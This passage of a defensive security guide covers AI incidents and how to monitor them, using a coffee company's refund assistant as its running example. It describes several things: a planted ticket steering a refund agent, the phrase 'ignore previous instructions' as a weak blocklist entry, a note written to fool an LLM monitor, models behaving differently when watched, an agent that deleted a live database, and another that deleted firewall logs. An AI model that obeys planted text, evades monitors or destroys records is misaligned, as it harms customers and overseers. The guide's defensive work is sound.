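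RAND, by contrast, says in its guide that most real-world failures originate in orchestration and "glue code", but gives no count or source. Its category is much broader than the name suggests, because it includes agent frameworks with "unclear or emergent behavior" and memory systems that store harmful content. An analyst using the groups above would place many of those failures in AI components. RAND also describes the information fed to a model as one of the most important attack surfaces.

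Security adviser Dennis Schumacher reaches a similar conclusion in NTT DATA's *5 misconceptions about AI security*. He says the problem was rarely in the model in the deployments he has reviewed. Many of the most serious weaknesses, in his view, are in the surrounding system, in how an organisation constructs prompts, which outside data it trusts, and what the model can access. He relies on his own experience and gives no figures.

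Much of the disagreement is about retrieved text. Someone who calls the data dangerous may be thinking of a document planted in an index. Schumacher would count that document as part of the surrounding system, because the organisation decided to trust it.

Several of these organisations sell a remedy for the problem they emphasise. IBM's article on the 2026 study promotes Guardium, its product for monitoring sensitive data. Cycode sells a platform that checks code and software dependencies, and it presents the same study as a reason to check them earlier. NTT DATA's article ends with an offer of a risk assessment. HiddenLayer and Protect AI, whose findings on malicious and flagged models support the case for watching model files, sell tools that scan models. Commercial interest is a smaller problem for findings about malicious files, which other researchers can check, than for a survey whose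 individual answers remain private. RAND sells no such product, but its claim about real-world failures is the hardest to check.

### Ten incidents counted twice

The table classifies ten cases by origin and enabling weakness. An asterisk marks a case with no known outside victim. The table classifies the Ultralytics case from the position of the people who installed the package. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attackers exploited a template injection flaw to get in and publish malicious versions.

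| Incident | Origin | Group | Main enabling weakness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak* | An email that Copilot retrieved | AI components | A filter that missed one kind of link | Application code |
| Fake Llama model* | Files in a model repository | AI components | Loading code that let the files run programs | Application code |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Uploaded datasets | AI components | A loader that trusted what the files contained | Application code |
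| Cline package | Probably a GitHub issue that an agent read | AI components | Shell access, a shared cache and an active npm token | Surroundings |
| Replit deletion | The agent's behaviour | AI components | Write access to the live database | Surroundings |
| Medicare portal | The agent's behaviour | AI components | A flaw in the portal's web software | Surroundings |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the system prompt | AI components | A review process that someone could bypass | Surroundings |
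| Asana connector | A bug in the connector | Application code | The same bug | Application code |
| Copilot and confidential emails | A fault in Microsoft's code | Application code | The same fault | Application code |
| Ultralytics package | An altered third-party package | Surroundings | A flaw that let attackers publish it | Surroundings |

The totals depend on the column:

| Counted by | AI components | Application code | Surroundings |
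|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Enabling weakness | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The zero is partly a result of defining an enabling weakness as a missing check, an excessive permission or a code flaw. An analyst who also counted a model's tendency to follow planted instructions would get a different number. But engineers can usually fix the three kinds of weakness in the definition, so a company that records incidents by what it fixed afterwards would get numbers close to those in the second row.

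The count of seven also depends on how incidents are classified and which ones are included. It falls to six if the analyst traces the Cline incident only as far as the stolen token, and to five if Grok's system prompt is then treated as application code.Еxcluding EchoLeak and the fake Llama model, which have no known outside victims, leaves three out of eight. Limiting the count to production AI systems would also exclude the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, which involved agents that OpenAI was testing. That would leave only the Replit deletion, one case out of six.

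These ten cases are well documented and illustrate different mechanisms, so they are not a representative sample. Neither seven in ten nor one in six is an estimate of how often incidents begin in AI components.

### What the records miss

Whether an incident enters a record depends on whether somebody notices it and then reports it:

recorded share of a type = (true share × chance of being recorded) / (sum of the same product over all types)

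Suppose 100 incidents happen, and half begin in AI components. If organisations detect and report 10% of that half and 40% of the other, the record will contain 5 incidents that began in AI components and 20 that began elsewhere. AI components will seem to account for 20% of incidents when the true share is 50%. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Such a difference is likely for poisoned training data. Developers discovered the Ultralytics attack quickly because the published package did not match the public source code and some of them noticed cryptocurrency mining on their machines. A poisoned model usually shows no such signs. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations reported a breach of their AI systems, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one.

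Including demonstrations biases the count in the other direction. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, includes attacks found during security testing in its definition of the field. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, had 31 AI case studies when Bieringer and colleagues compared databases in June 2025, and its sources included research papers as well as news reports. If researchers added 15 demonstrations to the invented record above, it would contain 20 cases in each half, but the share would be correct only because two unrelated errors cancelled out.

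Disclosure is mostly voluntary, and many companies give outsiders no way to report a problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may therefore have nobody at the company who will record it.

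The main public system for recording vulnerabilities, CVE, was designed for code. An entry normally identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product, which other people can examine. Bieringer and colleagues point out that AI flaws are much harder to document this way, because companies often keep their models and data secret. Many attacks also work against a whole class of models, so there may be no single faulty version to list. Only 320 of the 312,868 security discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected were linked to a CVE number. Most of those discussions concerned software, so CVE misses many ordinary software problems too.

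Databases designed for AI harm have the opposite gap. The OECD's proposed format for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields, but according to Bieringer and colleagues, none describes an attacker or their abilities. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to vendors and found that most concerned content safety. Counting those entries by cause would mainly measure how often chatbots produce harmful text.

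A honeypot is a decoy system that records attempts to break into it, so no victim has to notice and report the attack. But it can record only the attacks that its design attracts. An imitation model server left open to the internet could show how often strangers look for exposed servers and try stolen keys, but not how often someone poisons a dataset that a developer will use months later.

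## Where to place security monitoring

A company can't know whether its next incident will begin in a ticket, a model file or a stolen password, so it needs records from every place where one could begin, but it doesn't need an alert at each one. Alerts work best at tool calls and on servers, where normal behaviour varies little and attackers usually have to depart from it to cause harm. Elsewhere, false alarms are harder to avoid, and the records are more useful for finding out what happened and undoing it.

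### Eight points along the assistant's path

A sensor is anything that records activity at one point in a system, such as a few lines of logging code or a program that watches which processes start on a server. The table shows where eight sensors go in the coffee company's assistant.

| Sensor | What to record | What is normal | When to raise an alert | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Source, author, time and hash of each training example | Old conversations with replies by staff | An example differs from the original conversation | A false reply that an employee's account wrote at the time |
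| Training and fine-tuning | Dataset version, starting model, settings, test results, hash of the new weights | Planned runs on an approved dataset | An unapproved dataset, or a sharp change in test answers | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Model loading | File hash, format, template, loading options | Approved files, with remote code switched off | An unknown hash, or an option that lets files run code | A backdoor in approved weights |
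| Index writes | Document identifier, account, time, hash | Help articles from staff accounts | Text from any other account | A false claim in a staff article |
| Retrieval | Question, user, identifiers and scores of the passages | Passages the user may read | A passage the user may not read, or a new document that matches unrelated questions | Hostile text in a permitted passage |
| Model input and output | Full input and output, versions of the model and system prompt | Questions about orders and equipment | A password or another customer's address in a reply | Hostile instructions in unfamiliar wording |
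| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, refused calls | One refund per order, up to its price | A refund outside the policy, or repeated refusals | A harmful call that the policy allows |
| Host, network and identity | Processes, connections, logins, changes to permissions | One program that contacts a few known addresses | A shell, a new destination, or a credential in use from a new place | Harm through permitted tools |

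Data intake is easier to check when a second copy exists. The support system keeps its own history of conversations, and staff rarely have a reason to edit old ones. A nightly job can compare each training example with the original before any reformatting. A mismatch means somebody changed the text after it left the support system. The comparison won't detect a change that an intruder made to the original before it was copied.

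The company first opens a downloaded model on the machine that fine-tunes it. Checks on model loading belong there as well as on the production server, because code in a malicious pickle file would run there long before the fine-tuned version reached customers.

Retrieval records can reveal a document written to match many questions. An article on descaling should be retrieved mainly for questions about descaling. If a new document ranks in the top three for hundreds of unrelated questions on its first day, someone should read it. This check would not catch the refund thief's ticket, which only had to match the question he planned to ask.

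Failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls live monitoring of them essential, because an attacker may be refining a method. Once the coffee company limits refunds, a thief might search for the limit by asking for 900 euros, then 700, then 400, which succeeds. The two refusals would appear in the tool log but not in the payment records.

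A log of tool calls doesn't always show what the tools did. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in four other countries, warns that tools may operate outside the part of the system that a company monitors. The assistant's log contains the refund request, but only the payment service's log shows where the money went, so the company needs both.

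Sensors on data and models would also miss the open storage folder from the earlier example. Cloud misconfigurations tied as the most common cause in IBM's 2026 survey, so a company that monitored only its AI components would miss a common source of incidents.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Most activity in a working system is legitimate, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector examines N legitimate items and M malicious ones. It catches a share d of the malicious items and wrongly flags a share f of the legitimate ones. Then:

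share of alerts that are real = dM / (dM + fN)

Malspark's scan of Hugging Face covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious models. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other repositories would raise about 3,273 false alarms, so only 5 of its 3,278 alerts would be real. If each alert took ten minutes to check, staff would need about 546 hours to check them all. Malspark may have missed some malicious models, but even if there were 500 and the scanner caught every one, only about 13% of its alerts would be real.

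This workload falls mainly on the platform. The coffee company might download ten models a year, so the same scanner would average one false alarm a century there. Any alert would still probably be false, but checking it would take far less work than recovering from a malicious file.

A model server that starts a shell is a much easier case. The coffee company's server loads weights, receives text and returns text, which normally doesn't require a shell. Suppose an engineer opens one for maintenance twice a year, and a malicious file starts one once in ten years. Over ten years, the company would receive 21 alerts, of which only one, or about 5%, would be real. Staff can easily check about two alerts a year, and most would match a planned maintenance visit. A shell that nobody can explain would justify disconnecting the server immediately.

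The false alarm rate, f, is the share of legitimate behaviour that triggers an alert. Customers write about refunds in thousands of ways, so a rule broad enough to catch most planted instructions will also catch legitimate messages. Legitimate behaviour is much less likely to trigger an alert on a server that only ever runs one program. Alerts therefore work best where legitimate behaviour varies little and an attacker has to depart from it to do harm.

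A malicious pickle file can copy passwords and send them away without starting a shell. An alert on unfamiliar network addresses could catch this, unless the data goes to Hugging Face, as it did in the fake Llama case. The coffee company could close this gap by downloading and checking models on a separate machine. The production server would then have no reason to contact Hugging Face, so any attempt could raise an alert. Restricting a component in this way limits the damage it can do and makes alerts about it more reliable.

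### Where each incident could first come to light

The table compares the eight sensors on four kinds of incident. "Earliest" marks the company's first chance to catch the incident, and "later" marks another chance.

| Sensor | Poisoned fine-tuning set | Malicious model file | Planted ticket | Agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Earliest | No | No | No |
| Training and fine-tuning | Later, if tests include the trigger | No | No | No |
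| Model loading | No | Earliest | No | No |
| Index writes | No | No | Earliest | No |
| Retrieval | No | No | Later | No |
| Model input and output | Later | Later, if a template changes the input | Later | Earliest, if the agent writes down its plan |
| Tool calls | Later, if the backdoor uses a tool | Later, if a template misleads an agent | Later | Later |
| Host, network and identity | Only if someone misused an account to plant the data | Later | No | Later, if it goes beyond its tools |

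A later monitoring point is often more reliable than the earliest one. A rule against writing text from customers' accounts to the index would stop the planted ticket. But if the company needs tickets in the index, staff would have to recognise the hostile sentence among thousands of ordinary complaints. At the tool call, the code can compare the 400-euro refund with the order and the return record, whatever the ticket contains.

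If someone used a stolen password to alter the fine-tuning set, a login alert could come before any check of the data. An agent's written plan can also give early warning, but an agent may act without writing one, so the company still needs to check its tool calls.

Tool-call records and server monitoring together give the company at least one chance to catch each of the four kinds of incident, though sometimes only after harm has begun. They would miss a backdoor that only makes the model give customers bad advice, because the tools and server would behave normally. The company would need to examine the model's replies to find it.

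### One identifier for the whole conversation

Separate logs are difficult to use if nobody can connect them. The usual solution is a trace identifier, a random code that the application assigns to each conversation or task and passes to every component involved. Each component includes the code in its own records. The refund theft would leave this trace:

| Record | What it contains | In the refund theft |
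|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Trace identifier, customer account, time | The thief's second account |
| Retrieval | Document identifiers and scores | The planted ticket and two other passages |
| Model call | Hash of the weights, version of the system prompt, input and output | An approved model whose input includes the planted sentence |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments and result | A refund of 400 euros |
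| Credential | The identity that authorised the call | The refund tool's key |

An investigator who starts from the payment can find the conversation, the ticket it retrieved and the account that filed the ticket a week earlier. The investigator can also use the ticket's identifier to find every other conversation that retrieved the ticket, and so other refunds it may have influenced. Without a shared identifier, the investigator would have to match records by time, which would leave 30 candidates if 30 conversations were active in the same minute.

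The trace does not prove that the ticket caused the refund. To test that, the investigator can run the same model on the recorded input many times, with and without the ticket. If the model requests the refund in 19 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none without it, the ticket almost certainly caused the request. This test needs the exact weights, system prompt and retrieved text, which is a good reason to record their versions. It should use a dummy refund tool so that no money moves.

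If five agents share one key, the payment log can't show which of them made a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, has begun to standardise these records. It divides a trace into spans, each describing one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model and names each span after the operation and the model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the format to agents. A company can then use the same queries to search records from different suppliers' models.

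The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. A company that adopts them should record which version it uses, because a renamed field could silently break an alert. Recording of prompts and replies is also off by default, according to the database company Greptime (2026). A team that doesn't turn it on may find after an incident that it has a record of when the model ran but not of the input it received.

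*AgentTrace* (2026) describes a logging framework that records an agent's activity without changing the agent's code and sends the records to OpenTelemetry. More detailed records help investigators, but they still need another way to choose which of thousands of conversations to examine.

### How well detectors work on traces

Researchers have tried to detect attacks in such traces automatically, with mixed results. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 80,851 examples, many of them synthetic traces. The model correctly answered 74% of the questions on a multiple-choice security test but did much worse on 30 traces. It identified 9 of the 15 malicious traces, but called 10 of the 15 harmless ones malicious and the other five suspicious.

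The model therefore cleared none of the 15 harmless traces. The sample is small, but a detector that cleared 20% of harmless traces on average would have only about a 4% chance of clearing none of 15 (0.8^15). Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training examples, about 90% of which concerned attacks, and found that a better prompt didn't solve the problem. In one harmless trace, an agent queried a database, produced a PDF and emailed it as a report, and the model called this data theft. The coffee company's staff agent might follow the same steps for a genuine supplier.

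In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) obtained better results with simpler methods. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered what an agent sent to its tools, what the tools returned, or both. Zavrak measured each detector by the probability that it would rank a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

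| Information available to the detector | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments | Neural network | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of the arguments and responses | Neural network | 0.917 |
| Embeddings of the arguments and responses | Many combined decision trees | 0.975 |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that logs without content are poor for detecting these attacks. Scores also depend on how researchers divide their data. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the score without content rose from 0.640 to 0.898, largely because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks.

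The best method caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the normal ones. About 86% of the sessions in the dataset were attacks, so most of its alerts were correct. Suppose the coffee company has 10,000 conversations a month, ten of which involve an attack. The method would catch about nine and wrongly flag 709 normal conversations, so about one alert in 78 would be for a real attack.

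The detector might also perform worse outside this dataset. On a second set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784. In the main dataset, all the attacked sessions came from one language model while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's writing style. One of the neural networks caught only 21 of 57 attacks that changed just the arguments, as a thief might do by replacing one order number with another.

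Zavrak's detectors examine a session after it ends, so they can help an investigator but can't stop a refund. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for tool calls that come in an unexpected order or don't make sense together. According to Zavrak, it reported strong results but needs labelled examples for each scenario. It therefore suits a refund assistant, which repeats a few procedures, better than an agent that can do almost anything.

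### What official guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. The agencies that wrote it include the US National Security Agency, the NCSC and the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies. They advise companies to monitor all of an agent's operations, including tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, as well as its final answers. They also recommend recording changes to identities and permissions, and comparing an agent's own reports with independent logs.

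The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners emphasize protecting the logs. In one of their hypothetical examples, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete them, so it does. The guidance therefore recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete audit records. A company can prevent agents from altering past entries by immediately sending each one to a separate system that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

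The guidance does not rank its many recommendations or estimate how often each would detect an attack. It also advises companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which could exclude some agents that already handle customers' money and records.

The NCSC wants companies to manage the risk of prompt injection through careful design and operation, rather than rely on a product to remove it. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC recommends logging the model's full input and output, along with any tool use. It also warns that blocking familiar phrases is ineffective, since an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways. An alert for "ignore previous instructions" may catch careless attackers, but a message that doesn't trigger it is not necessarily safe.

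*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST survey, describes monitoring problems but gives no equivalent instructions. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 outside experts. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards and uncertainty about what to measure. Some did not know what their organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. The survey also found that logs are often scattered across systems, which makes a shared trace identifier harder to introduce than the refund example suggests.

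There is no agreed standard yet, so a small company can't just buy a product that implements one. It has to decide what its assistant should normally do and who will respond when the assistant does something else.

### The costs of monitoring

Following the NCSC's advice to save full inputs and outputs creates a second store of private data. The model's input can include a customer's address, passages from other people's tickets and passwords pasted into a message. An intruder who reaches the logs could read all of this without compromising the assistant. Customers who ask the company to delete their data will also expect it to delete the logged copies.

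One compromise is to keep the text in a restricted store for a short period, such as 30 days, and keep identifiers, hashes and tool calls for longer. Software can remove recognisable passwords and card numbers before the text is stored. But an attack discovered after 30 days would be harder to explain, and Zavrak's results suggest that detection without content is weak. The company has to weigh the privacy of every customer against a better chance of investigating a few incidents.

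Long agent runs produce a surprising amount of data. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the context contains 1,000 × t tokens at step t. Saving all of it at every step of a 500-step run would require:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 1,000 × 500 × 501 / 2 ≈ 125 million tokens

Saving only the new text at each step would take 500,000 tokens, about 250 times fewer, and software could still rebuild the context at any step. If the scaffolding trims old text, the log also has to record what it removed.

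Checking an action before it happens causes delay. A half-second check on each tool call adds more than four minutes to a 500-step run. The coffee company can avoid most of this delay by checking only actions that are hard to reverse. It might let the assistant look up orders freely but hold any refund above 100 euros until an employee approves it. If the limit is too low, employees will face a long queue and may start approving requests without reading them.

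A language model used for monitoring can itself be attacked. The joint guidance recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but that agent may read the same hostile text as the first. The thief could add a note to the ticket telling any reviewer that the refund is already approved. If both agents use the same model, a note that deceives one may well deceive the other.

The company can reduce this danger by giving the monitor no tools and showing it only the proposed action and the relevant policy. The monitor should be able to stop a refund or send it to an employee, but never to override a limit in the application code. An attacker who deceived the monitor would then escape its detection but gain no new powers. Rao and colleagues also raise the concern that models may behave differently when they are monitored. Records of what tools and servers did are therefore more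 dependable than a model's account of its own behaviour.

### Responding when there is no code to patch

Developers fix an ordinary software flaw by changing the code and releasing a new version. If the cause is a ticket or a set of weights, there may be no faulty code to correct. The company then needs other ways to return the system to a safe state, some of which it has to prepare in advance.

| Problem | First step | Repair | How to check the repair |
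|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket | Switch off the refund tool | Withdraw the ticket and all its passages, or rebuild the index | Ask the thief's question again and confirm that the ticket does not appear |
| Poisoned fine-tuning set | Restore weights from before the poisoned examples arrived | Remove the examples and fine-tune a clean model again | Test the trigger if anyone knows it, and compare refund decisions with the older model |
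| Malicious model file | Disconnect the server | Build a new server, load an approved model and replace every credential the old server could read | Confirm that the old credentials no longer work |
| Agent exceeding its task | Stop the run and revoke the agent's credentials | Reduce its permissions and reverse its changes where possible | Confirm that the same action now fails |

A separate off switch for each tool is useful because staff who can only shut down the whole assistant may hesitate while they look for proof. If they can disable refunds and leave the assistant answering questions, a false alarm causes little disruption. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, also calls for ways to roll systems back to the last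 known safe state.

Restoring old weights works only if the company kept them, along with the matching system prompt, chat template and application code. It also has to know which version is clean. Intake records can show when the poisoned examples arrived. If they arrived in March, weights saved in April won't help. The company should keep a copy of the suspect weights for investigators, but store it where no production server can load it.

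If the company replaces or rolls back the model that creates embeddings, it has to rebuild the whole index, because embeddings from different models generally aren't comparable. Otherwise, questions and articles would be embedded by different models, and the assistant might retrieve irrelevant passages even though every document was sound.

When a server may still contain malicious code, staff should disconnect it before issuing new credentials, or the intruder could steal those too. They should then check that the old credentials no longer work. This test could have revealed Cline's mistake with its npm tokens.

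Some actions can't be undone, so checking them beforehand is more useful than any alert afterwards. The company can ask the payment service to recover 400 euros, but it can't recall an email that has delivered customers' addresses to a stranger. It may have to warn the customers and, depending on the law, inform a regulator.

### What a small team should do first

A team of two or three people can't build all eight sensors at once. For the coffee company, a sensible order would be:

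1. Limit what each tool can do, and log every call and refusal with a trace identifier. The refund limit prevents the largest losses even if every other sensor fails.
2. Collect server, network and login records in a separate system. Raise alerts for unexpected shells, unfamiliar destinations and new administrative rights, and make sure somebody receives them at weekends.
3. Allow only approved model files with known hashes, and switch off remote code. These checks need little attention after the team has set them up.
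4. Keep customers' tickets out of the refund assistant's index, and record who supplied each document.
5. Save old weights, prompts and index sources, then practise restoring them. A rehearsal may reveal that an essential file is missing.
6. Store model inputs and outputs for a limited time, with strict controls on who can read them.
7. Add checks on training data before the next fine-tuning run. A company that never fine-tunes can skip this step.
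8. Try a learned detector on past conversations before using its alerts. If most are false and staff have no time to check them, leave it out.

The order would change for a different product. A company that trains models for other businesses should put training data much nearer the top, because one poisoned dataset could affect all its customers. An assistant that answers questions without tools needs less monitoring of actions and more attention to private information in its replies.

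Code review, static analysis and dependency scanning should continue throughout. Most teams already have these checks, and the joint guidance advises companies to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity work. The checks can find a vulnerable version of a library such as diffusers, or a line that disables safe loading. In five of the ten incidents classified earlier, the main enabling weakness was in application code. The coffee company's refund limit is also application code, so a reviewer can notice if someone removes it.
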